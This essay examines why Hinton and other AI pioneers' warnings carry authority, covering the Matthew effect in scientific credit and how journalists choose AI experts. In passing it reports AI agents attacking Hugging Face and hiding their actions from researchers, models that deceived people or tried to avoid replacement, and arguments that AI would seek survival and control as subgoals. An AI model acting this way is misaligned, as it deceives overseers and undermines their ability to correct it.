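# Prominent Scientists and the Authority of Their Warnings About AI

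## Who the prominent researchers are and what they have warned of

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell are among the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, which computer scientists regard as their field's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have warned for years that AI could do great harm, including causing human extinction, but LeCun thinks that fear is misplaced. Journalists and legislators often treat such warnings, especially Hinton's, as authoritative predictions about AI.

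### Neural networks and their pioneers

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on a single number. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the last layer gives an answer, such as "cat". The program sets the weights itself, starting with random ones. It compares its answer on each example with the correct answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough of these steps, the network can often classify photographs that were not among its examples. "Deep learning" is the use of networks with many layers.

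Hinton came to the idea by thinking about the brain. According to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he learned how a hologram stores an image and wondered whether the brain might likewise spread each memory across a whole network of cells. He pursued this at Cambridge and Edinburgh, when most AI researchers saw little value in it. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the error-correcting procedure, called backpropagation, widely known, though others had worked out versions of it earlier and credit for it is still disputed. The public breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in the leading image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test photographs, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.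 Google then bought their company for $44 million, according to Confino's *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (2024).

LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto as a young researcher, then built networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten digits. Their design became the standard for images. He ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 and left at the end of 2025 to start a company. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, showed with colleagues in 2003 that a network could learn to predict the next word of a text by turning each word into a list of numbers, a precursor of the method used in today's chatbots. Of the three, only he never took a job at a large technology company. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems without goals of their own.

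People call these three the founders of deep learning because they stuck with it while it was unfashionable and made it work. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described artificial neurons in 1943, before any of the three was born, so Confino gives Hinton too much credit in writing that he won the Nobel Prize for "discovering neural networks". Hinton shared the prize with the physicist John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with such networks possible.

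Russell's standing comes from his teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, and from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, which a large share of the world's AI students have learned from since 1995. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective is dangerous whenever people have specified that objective imperfectly, and that engineers should instead build machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

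### How Hinton became the best-known voice

On 1 May 2023, news broke that Hinton had left Google after ten years. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work and saw how hard it would be to keep bad actors from misusing it. Two days later Hinton, then 75, spoke by video to a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An Associated Press story by Matt O'Brien, carried by Fortune, reported that he had retired to speak more freely and had only recently changed his mind about how well the systems could reason. He told the audience he was not sure the problem had a solution.

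Hinton was moved to warn about AI partly by how quickly networks can learn and how easily they can share what they learn. Researchers had long held that networks need far more data than people do to learn anything, but according to Fortune (2023), Hinton argued that a system like OpenAI's GPT-4 picks up new things quickly once trained. Two copies of a network also have the same weights, so engineers can transfer anything one copy learns to the other by passing on the changes, while a physicist has to teach others what she knows, which is slow. Hinton had also asked a chatbot why a joke he had made up was funny, and it explained the joke correctly. Confino describes this as the impetus for his going public.

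Hinton's copying argument is the stronger of the two because it follows from how the machines work, which he understands as well as anyone. The joke is only one anecdote, and a program that can explain a joke is still a long way from one that can take power. Neither argument includes a date or a probability.

Hinton's resignation from Google added to his credibility because he left in order to speak and seemed to have no commercial motive. That is some evidence that he means what he says, though at 75 he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press that he should have spoken up during his decade of influence at the company, especially in 2020, when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had studied the harms of language models. Hinton had also invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief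 executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. If anything, that investment gave Hinton a reason to keep quiet. In 2023 he told the New Statesman that he believed his own conclusion only intellectually, because emotionally it was "too awful".

Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024 changed how writers told his story. Confino cast him as "both Prometheus and Cassandra", the bringer of fire and the prophet whom nobody believes, and compared him to Einstein and Oppenheimer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* observes that the story of how he became "the godfather of AI" has reached "mythic status" in the tech world, and adds that he may be even more famous for turning against his own work. A researcher in this position is a *hero scientist*, someone whom the public and press treat as the embodiment of a field and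 its conscience. The term describes how others treat the researcher, who may be right or wrong. Prizes alone do not confer the role. LeCun has the same Turing Award as Hinton, but nobody casts him as the conscience of AI, presumably because people find a founder who regrets his work more interesting than one who says that things will be fine.

Hinton took his warnings to the US Senate on 16 September 2026, when he addressed a private briefing called by Senator Bernie Sanders. Curi (2026) reported beforehand in *Scoop* that Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, would also attend. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The picture that circulated afterwards was of Hinton, and it heads the web page for KUAR's radio interview with him, *The 'godfather'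 of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026), and a *Fortune* article about his views.

Hinton told reporters after the briefing that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Three weeks later, in a podcast interview with Nayeema Raza, he put the time left for preparation at one or two years, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the interview. The small difference suggests that both figures are ways of saying "soon" rather than the output of a model. He also told Raza that the briefing had made him slightly more hopeful about politicians, but that the senators who came were the ones who already worried about AI.

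In October he answered an attack on his predictions from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In early November he said that humanity might have been better off never developing the technology. Later that month Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News in Britain asked him whether AI could really exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he replied (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

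### Misuse, jobs and loss of control

Hinton stressed the danger of misuse when he left Google, and he still speaks of it. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* (November 2026) reports his concern that someone could use AI to shut down the world's financial systems or cause huge power failures. He expects that it may take such a catastrophe before governments regulate AI. Bengio said in 2023 that his main concern was misuse, and named cyberattacks, disinformation and the destabilising of democracies.

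Hinton's worry about jobs is mostly about who gains. Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* quotes him as saying that a large rise in productivity ought to make everyone better off, but that the workers AI replaces will be worse off and the firm that supplies the AI will do much better than the firm that uses it. By November 2026 he was talking of a "huge gap between rich and poor" and of society tearing apart. According to the summary by 虎嗅网, the first losses will be in work that happens on a screen and has clear inputs and outputs, such as junior programming and data analysis. In an example from his own work, Hinton discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and reported back within minutes. The same work would once have taken him a week, though he still had to choose the question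 and make sense of the result. Bengio had raised the disruption of the labour market years before ChatGPT existed.

Hinton's best-known warning is that people could lose control of AI. Bengio told the Associated Press in 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that he was more optimistic by nature and that simply announcing doom would help nobody. He has since moved closer to Hinton's position. When he launched LawZero in June 2025, he cited tests in which advanced models had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts write for governments. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, covers misuse, labour markets and loss of control, and records that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

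### What a warning contains

A *warning* here means a public statement that a harm may occur and that someone should act on it. It combines a forecast, a judgement of severity and, often, a policy demand, and listeners tend to treat these as a single claim. An interview that Hinton gave to the *Atlantic* on 24 September 2026 shows how the parts can be separated (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

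The forecast concerns how an AI system will pursue a goal. A moderately intelligent system told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one, Hinton said, would realise that its users wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world. But even a really smart system could be dangerous, because almost any task goes better if the system survives to finish it and controls whatever stands in the way. Survival and control therefore become *subgoals*, aims that nobody assigned and that the system derives from the goal it was given. As evidence, Hinton cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ordered to exploit a software flaw had worked together and hidden what they did from the researchers. The attack supports the claim that agents will take steps their makers did not want, but it supports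 much less directly the claim that such steps would add up to a takeover.

Hinton described two outcomes of differing severity in the same interview. In one, the AI gets rid of people. In the other, a benevolent AI far cleverer than people takes control because that is how to get things done, and pushes people aside only where it must. The first is clearly an *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Whether the second is one depends on how permanent the loss of control is and what life is like afterwards. Knowledge of neural networks is of little help in answering those questions.

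Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models for the government. He said the senators had responded well when this was compared to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies prove their products safe. He thinks regulation should act as a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. This part of his message is the hardest to pin down, at least in the press. Two months later, Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down fast, while 虎嗅网 reports him insisting that AI will not stop and that nobody should refuse to use it. The positions are compatible, since AI can be slowed and steered at the same time, but a reader who saw only one of the three articles would get a different idea of what he wants depending on which one it was.

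A little arithmetic shows why it pays to keep the parts separate. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *H* its size, *r* the fraction of the risk that a measure would remove, and *C* the measure's cost. Judged by expected value, the measure is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

The forecast supplies *p* and the judgement of severity supplies *H*. If *H* is the loss of everyone, even a small *p* can justify considerable expense, so Hinton's demand can make sense without an exact number. But he does need *r* and *C*, which depend on regulators, companies and rival states. Kennedy reports an argument from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it should press on in case China gets there first. This amounts to claiming that *r* is small, because if one country slows down, another will build the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario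 Amodei, warns of extinction much as Hinton does, so the two disagree largely about the demand, while LeCun disputes the forecast.

Kennedy also argued for trusting Hinton by asking "why wouldn't you listen to a man who’s devoted his life" to the science of how AI works. The question invites *deference*, which goes further than listening. To defer is to believe or act on a claim because of who makes it, without assessing the argument oneself. Everyone has to do this sometimes, for instance with doctors and electricians. Two days before the Senate briefing, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported that Hinton considers loss of control a significant risk but thinks experts who put odds on it are only guessing. Anyone who defers to him about the risk should presumably also defer to him about the odds.

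The remaining questions are why the press, the public and governments listen to these people in particular, whether their judgement about the dangers of AI is likely to be good, and how far everyone else should defer to it.

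## How a scientist's reputation grows beyond the work behind it

Hinton first earned recognition for his scientific work, but a scientist's fame does not grow in proportion to the work. A well-known scientist gets more credit for a discovery than an unknown one would for the same discovery, and that credit makes further credit easier to get. Sociologists call this the *Matthew effect*. It helps explain why a few AI researchers are much more famous than colleagues who did comparable work.

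### How credit attracts credit

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. He relied largely on interviews his colleague Harriet Zuckerman had held with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her this. He took their word seriously because they benefited from the imbalance. He named the effect after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises abundance to everyone who already has.

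According to the laureates Zuckerman interviewed, famous scientists get more credit than they deserve mostly when they write a paper with an unknown scientist or when the two make the same discovery independently. Readers of a joint paper remember the name they already know, and when two people have the same idea, the better-known one tends to get the credit. One physicist, who had resented this as a young man, told Zuckerman that he was now probably getting credit for things other people had worked out first.

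The process starts with attention. No scientist can read everything, and the surveys that Merton cites found that any one chemist read about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. Psychologists chose 15% to 23% of their reading based on who wrote it. So a paper by a famous scientist gets more readers, and they read it more carefully because they expect it to be important. Careful readers get more out of a paper, which seems to confirm that expectation. Recognition then brings money, equipment and the most promising students, which may help the scientist do better work and earn more recognition.

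An eminent scientist's reputation rarely shrinks. Merton compared it to a ratchet, since a Nobel laureate is a laureate for life. Prizes also turn small differences in merit into large differences in standing. The French Academy has only forty seats, and Merton said that people who deserved one but never got it, such as Descartes, Molière and Proust, occupied the "41st chair". He applied the term to the Nobel Prize as well, citing Mendeleev, who drew up the periodic table.

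### What luck alone can do

A simple model shows how this process could separate two people of equal ability. Two researchers, A and B, start with one unit of credit each. Each new unit goes to one of them, with a probability equal to that person's current share of the credit. The first new unit is therefore a coin toss. If A wins it, she has two units out of three and a 2/3 chance of the next one. If she wins that too, her chance rises to 3/4. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn, after George Pólya, who pictured it as drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

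Suppose that *n* new units have gone out and A has won *k* of them. Any particular order of wins and losses that leads to this result has the probability

*k*! × (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

Every order in which A wins *k* of the *n* new units has the same probability, because the same numbers get multiplied together. There are *n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!) such orders, and multiplying this count by the probability of each order gives 1/(*n* + 1). This does not depend on *k*, so A is as likely to win all the new units as none of them, or exactly half. As *n* grows, her share settles to a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

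A therefore has a 20% chance of ending with at least 80% of the credit. B has the same chance, so the probability that one of them will is 40%. On average, the leader ends up with three-quarters of the total. Early luck matters a lot, because whoever wins the first new unit finishes ahead three times out of four. If a fair coin decided every unit instead, both shares would approach one half.

After a few hundred units, the shares hardly change. Someone who first looked at that point would see a large, stable gap and would probably attribute it to a difference in talent.

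The model is extreme because nobody in it ever looks at the work. Its results also depend on the starting point. If each researcher starts with ten units, as if peers had first judged much of their work on its merits, the chance that one ends with 80% or more falls from 40% to about 0.3%. Luck can therefore have a large effect, but only if people begin relying on reputation early and rely on it heavily. Researchers can measure how heavily people rely on it.

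### The same work under different names

Merton had little more than anecdotes on this point. In the best of them, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the Rayleigh story in an experiment. Two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, a young researcher at the same university, had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The fairest comparison is among the 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before they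 saw any name. In this group, 65% of those then shown Inoua's name recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those shown no name and 23% of those shown Smith's. About 21% of those shown Smith's name wanted to accept the paper as it stood, compared with 2% of those shown no name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the figures and tables.

These reviewers were specialists who had the whole paper in front of them and had been asked by the editor for their own judgement, so they had little need to defer to reputation, yet they did. The effect may be smaller in more typical cases, since the estimate comes from a single paper and the gap between a laureate and a beginner is about as wide as any in science. Reviewers who knew from the start that they would be reading Inoua's work were also milder, which offset part of his disadvantage.

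Another test comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet and announces each new proposal by email. From about 2000 to 2003, when it had a backlog of submissions, its clerks sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) compared the outcomes of 3,719 unsolicited proposals. Having a prominent author, meaning one who had chaired a working group, raised the chance of publication by 10 percentage points if the email included that author's name. If the email omitted it, the advantage was only 3 to 4 points, even though anyone could find the name by opening the document. Naming the author in the email accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit, or up to three-quarters according to the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). The exact fraction is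 uncertain because only 127 of the proposals had a chair's name missing.

The name mainly brought attention. Engineers discussed a proposal on more mailing lists when they could see that a chair had helped write it. Hiding the name made no difference to proposals that a working group had more or less commissioned, presumably because people would have read those anyway.

Prizes seem to do much less for work that other scientists have already had time to assess. In *Matthew*, a 2012 working paper published in a journal in 2014, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a great honour that brings a large budget. They looked only at papers from before the appointment, since an honour cannot improve a paper that is already in print. They paired 3,636 of these with papers by other prize-winning scientists from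 the same journal and year that had collected citations at almost the same rate. If the investigator's paper gained more citations than its pair after the appointment, the new status was the likely reason.

On the whole, the award barely increased citations to a scientist's earlier papers. Papers at least three years old at the time of the award gained nothing. Those from the year before it gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, on top of the 68 that a comparable paper received, which moved them from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for unusually novel work and for scientists who had been less eminent before. Azoulay says in MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* that the effect exists but is not "overwhelming".

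These results are compatible. A well-known name strongly influences people who have little else to go on, such as a reviewer with a new manuscript or an engineer with eighty proposals a week to get through. Its influence is weak once a paper has a record of its own. A forecast that AI may escape human control has no such record, and most of the people who hear it cannot check the reasoning. If the pattern extends from journals to public life, which none of these studies tested, a famous name should matter most in warnings about AI.

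### Money follows the winners

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied how winning an early grant affected later funding in a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. A strict cut-off in the reviewers' scores decided who got the money. Applicants just above and just below it were about equally good, and fell on one side or the other largely by chance. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

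The winners did not go on to publish more or be cited more than the losers. Part of the gap in later funding arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the next big grant, compared with 59% of the winners. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of losers got a later grant, a much smaller difference that could by itself be due to chance. Their model of all the applicants did support a Matthew effect, and this too came mostly from earlier winners being more likely to apply for later grants. Reviewers did not consistently favour earlier winners.

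In funding, at least, the effect is real but moderate, and it comes less from biased judges than from people with early success continuing to apply while others drop out. Something similar may happen with public warnings, since researchers who have never been asked for comment are unlikely to seek press attention themselves.

### When a star dies

Status may also affect which ideas get a hearing. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the deaths of eminent life scientists who were still active. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents die out. Premature deaths help researchers study the effect of losing a leader because their timing is unrelated to the state of the field.

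The working-paper version covers 452 such scientists. After a star died, former collaborators published much less in the star's subfields. Other scientists published 8.6% more on average, according to Azoulay and colleagues, and many of them had not worked in the area before. They drew on different literature from the insiders, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leadership while the star was alive. Even after the death, fewer newcomers entered subfields that the star's circle tightly controlled. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

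An increase of 8.6% is modest, and citations are an imperfect measure of whether the new ideas were better. But the finding affects how much weight agreement among experts deserves. Some researchers who would have disagreed with a living star have gone to work on something else, so a subfield can look more united than it would if everyone with a view had joined in. A newcomer who judges by how many researchers in the subfield agree with the star will overestimate the support for the star's opinions.

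Prominent scientists disagree publicly about the dangers of AI, which makes it easier for young researchers to challenge any one of them. A young researcher who disagrees with Hinton can cite LeCun in support, and vice versa.

### Who gets the credit for deep learning

Several people discovered backpropagation, the error-correcting procedure that made Hinton famous. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the core of the method in 1970 as a way of tracking rounding errors in computer calculations. Paul Werbos proposed it for models resembling neural networks in his 1974 thesis, and in 1985 LeCun and David Parker each described their own versions. Rumelhart also came up with it independently. His 1986 paper with Hinton and Williams added a clear demonstration that a network trained this way forms useful internal representations that nobody has programmed into it. Hinton told the writer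 Martin Ford in 2018 that press reports calling him the inventor were wrong, and that he had received too much credit. Zuckerman's physicist had said much the same about himself half a century earlier.

Hinton, a famous professor, entered the 2012 image-recognition contest with two students, Sutskever and Krizhevsky. According to the Computer History Museum, he likes to say that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work and he himself got the Nobel Prize. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and became well known, and people then remembered his part in the contest. Krizhevsky, the paper's first author, left research, and few people outside the field know his name. The laureates of the 1960s had also said that junior authors get their share of the credit later, if they go on to do something else that people notice.

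Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, is the most persistent critic of how credit has been assigned. He and Sepp Hochreiter invented the "long short-term memory", a type of network that companies used for much of their speech recognition and translation in the 2010s. For over a decade he has accused Hinton, LeCun and Bengio of republishing other people's ideas without credit, and he objected at length to their Turing Award. He points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine by 1965, that Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a network for images in Japan by 1979, and that his own group won image-recognition contests in 2011, a year before Hinton's students. *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism* (2024), his response to Hinton and Hopfield's Nobel Prize, argues that Shun'ichi Amari published the "Hopfield network" ten years before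 Hopfield.

Schmidhuber is mostly right about the dates. Plagiarism is a much stronger charge, because it implies that the later researchers knew of the earlier work and hid it. Hinton says that he and his co-authors did not know the history of backpropagation in 1986. Schmidhuber also has an interest in the dispute, because his account shifts much credit to his own laboratory. Some of his claims rest on loose resemblances. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced a popular way of generating images in 2014, denies that it was a variant of something Schmidhuber had published in the early 1990s.

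A scientific contribution also involves more than being first. Merton argued that a discovery helps science only when other scientists notice and use it. By that standard, the 1986 paper and the 2012 contest deserve much of their fame. Linnainmaa's thesis did not lead anyone to work on neural networks. But prize committees and newspapers tend not to distinguish between inventing something and getting others to adopt it, and the label "godfather of AI" covers both.

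The dispute affects how much the title "father of AI" should count as a reason to believe someone, though not whether AI is dangerous. Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* in 2023 that people should not fear AI, and the newspaper's headline gave him that title. If the prize committees had accepted his account of the field's history, its most decorated founder might now be giving interviews to reassure the public.

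Hinton's reputation has also drawn attention to arguments that he did not originate. The argument he made about survival and control as subgoals goes back at least to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a bestselling book in 2014. Neither got as much coverage as Hinton did in May 2023. This comparison is less clean than the finance paper experiment, because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and reporters were looking for stories about AI. Still, Hinton's name very likely made some difference, and news mentions of experts tend to cluster on a few people.

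### What an earned reputation tells an outsider

Defenders of deference can reply that scientists mostly earn their status and that ignoring it would be foolish. Merton would have agreed with much of this. He thought the Nobel committees very seldom honoured poor work, and that their real failing was leaving good people out. He reported that laureates often threw away papers that fell short of their own standards, so readers have good reason to expect more from the ones they publish. Great scientists also produce more. Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made, and it took 30 other people to match his contribution to them.

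Simcoe and Waguespack tested whether the engineers' trust in big names was reasonable. If reviewers had been too lenient with famous authors, the proposals they approved from those authors should have turned out worse than the rest. They did not, judging by how often later patents cited them. The results for citations in academic articles were less clear, and fellow engineers cited the chairs' proposals more often, perhaps out of respect. The tentative conclusion was that a name had been a fair guide to quality. This is compatible with the finding that names swayed the outcome, because people can give an informative cue more weight than it deserves, as they surely did with the figures and tables in Smith's paper.

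A scientist's reputation is more useful to someone who cannot follow the technical work than to a reviewer, because that person has nothing better to judge by. Reputation is evidence of the quality of the work that earned it. Hinton's record on how neural networks learn is about as strong as anyone's, and Schmidhuber's objections would lower it only a little. Whether that kind of success makes a person good at forecasting is a separate question.

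Admirers often cast Hinton as a lone believer who backed neural networks when nearly everyone else thought them a dead end and turned out to be right, so people should listen to his warnings now. But LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber, Fukushima and others also kept working on neural networks, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute paid for a programme that brought Hinton together with like-minded colleagues. The story also leaves out the believers who were wrong, which is a bigger problem. If a hundred researchers each devoted a career to a different unpopular idea, and every idea had a 5% chance of working out however good the researcher's judgement, about five would succeed. Journalists would write profiles crediting those five with foresight and would not interview the other ninety-five.

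Hinton spent decades making neural networks work, so his success owed more to skill than a winning bet does. But the work took a talent for research and a good deal of stubbornness, and even with both, he was surprised in 2023 by how capable the machines had become.

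## How the press chooses and presents its AI experts

Most people learn what AI researchers think from journalists, who decide which researchers to call and how to describe them. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, British and American reporters relied on very few people, most of whom were not the researchers other scientists cited most. Coverage has grown enormously since then, and reporters now quote many more people. Hinton still stands out, partly because his story is a good one to tell.

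### Ten names out of 150

The best study of the earlier period is the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues at Oxford published in 2019. They used Google Scholar, an index of academic work, to find the 150 most cited AI researchers with UK university email addresses and the 150 most cited with US ones. Then they counted how often each name appeared in AI stories in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between 1980 and September 2019.

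Ten researchers received 76.9% of the mentions in the UK, and ten received 70% in the US. On average, a researcher in the British top ten had about 47 times as many mentions as one of the other 140. In the US the ratio was about 33. More than half of the researchers in each country had no mentions, although together they had more than half of the citations.

Among leading academics, scientific standing did little to explain who got into the news. The ten most cited researchers in the UK had 27.4% of the citations but 7.5% of the news mentions, and the ten most cited in the US had 20.2% and 3.6%. Brennen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for career length, field, gender and company ties, and found no significant link between citations and mentions. Everyone on the list was a leading academic, so these results do not mean that reporters were quoting obscure researchers.

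The 16% of researchers with ties to a company received 64.8% of the press mentions but 18.3% of the citations. In the model, a researcher with company ties got an estimated 35 or so times as many mentions as one without in the UK, and about 21 times as many in the US, though the margin of error is large. It is also unclear whether the ties or the press attention came first. Google and its rivals were hiring well-known academics at the time, and some may have been hired because they were already in the news.

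The sample does not include Hinton or Bengio, whose university posts were in Canada. Hinton still fits the pattern, since he divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for ten years.

### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed British technology journalists, who mostly attributed the habit to lack of time. A new source takes hours to find and may have nothing usable to say, whereas a familiar one will deliver a clear quote before the deadline. One journalist said broadcasters tend to stick too long with somebody who has "a plausible manner". Reporters at tabloids and online outlets often have traffic targets as well, which give them another reason to repeat whatever worked last time.

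Some journalists also take quotes from other outlets' articles or from press releases and write new stories around them. A tabloid reporter told the Reuters Institute researchers that this came close to stealing. A single interview can therefore produce a dozen articles. A reader who sees Hinton quoted in all of them may assume that a dozen journalists each decided he was the right person to ask, when perhaps only one did. This is another example of the Matthew effect, produced here by reporters rather than reviewers.

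Company press offices help their researchers get coverage. One journalist estimated that he got at least one email a day that mentioned AI, and few universities can compete with that. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly.

The reporters who cover AI are also a small group. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, cite earlier work by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman on what they called "alpha journalists". In Nguyen and Hekman's sample of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years, Cade Metz had written more than 200, or about one in fifteen. In 2023, Hinton explained to Metz, by then a *New York Times* reporter, why he was leaving Google. If a few reporters produce so much of the coverage, a researcher whom one of them trusts has a considerable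 advantage.

### Whether industry dominates

The launch of ChatGPT greatly increased the demand for people who could explain AI. Ryazanov and colleagues found that 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites published an average of 132 articles about AI per month in the six months before the launch and 842 in the six months after it. They also used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. Sentences reporting what someone had said made up a larger share after the launch, as did sentences about executives, politicians and other leaders. They conclude that experts and leaders had become more central to the coverage.

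Two later counts differ widely on who these speakers were. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2025) covers 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers published between November 2022 and April 2024. It records 1,247 appearances by people who commented on the technology. Business accounted for 30.07% of these appearances, science for 29.83%, and politicians and officials for about 12%.

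*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of the *New York Times*'s AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. The rest included academics, officials and campaigners. Barakat also noted that the newspaper's reporters called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

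Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Newspapers quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because his company is the news, not necessarily because reporters want an independent opinion from him. Barakat's sample includes a story about a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's company X. American papers also cover Silicon Valley as a domestic industry, whereas German papers have fewer large AI companies nearby and plenty of professors. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 Reuters Institute study of Britain, which found that 33% of the sources in AI stories came from industry and about half as many from universities. Industry's share was about the same in the German papers, but they quoted more scientists.

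The tie in Germany also looks less even when the speakers are sorted by what they contributed. Among those Lüders and colleagues classed as experts, about 41% were people who build AI systems, most of them from companies. That was about twice the share who gave scientific explanations of how the systems work (about 20%). Another 25% discussed the ethics. These figures are rough, because the two coders did not always agree on the categories.

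| Study | Sample | Industry | Universities and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Mentions of 300 leading academics, UK and US, 1980–2019 | 65% went to academics with company ties | 35% went to academics without them |
| Nielsen, on the 2018 study | Sources in British AI coverage | 33% | 17% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Speakers in ten German newspapers, 2022–2024 | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | People quoted in the *New York Times*, early 2024 | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |

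The tone of a news story about AI varies with whom it quotes. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles on AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. When the only people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, 71% of the articles focused mainly on its benefits, compared with 12% when nobody quoted had a stake. Some of this gap reflects the type of story, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call its maker. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the system themselves, which is sensible because researchers seeking grants can also have reason to promote their projects.

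Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about AI's effects on society and the economy, and attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. Reporters writing such stories need sources willing to talk about society as a whole, whether or not those sources have studied it.

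The German papers spread their attention much more widely than the Reuters Institute figures suggest. Musk, whom they quoted most, made 33 of the 1,247 appearances and Altman made 32, so no ten people can have had more than about 26% of the total. The two results are closer than they seem, because Brennen and colleagues compared academics only with other academics. The German count also includes executives, politicians and teachers who had tried the chatbot, and counting more people lowers each person's share. Still, Musk and Altman are businessmen and neither has become the conscience of the field, so Hinton must owe that role to something other than how often reporters quote him.

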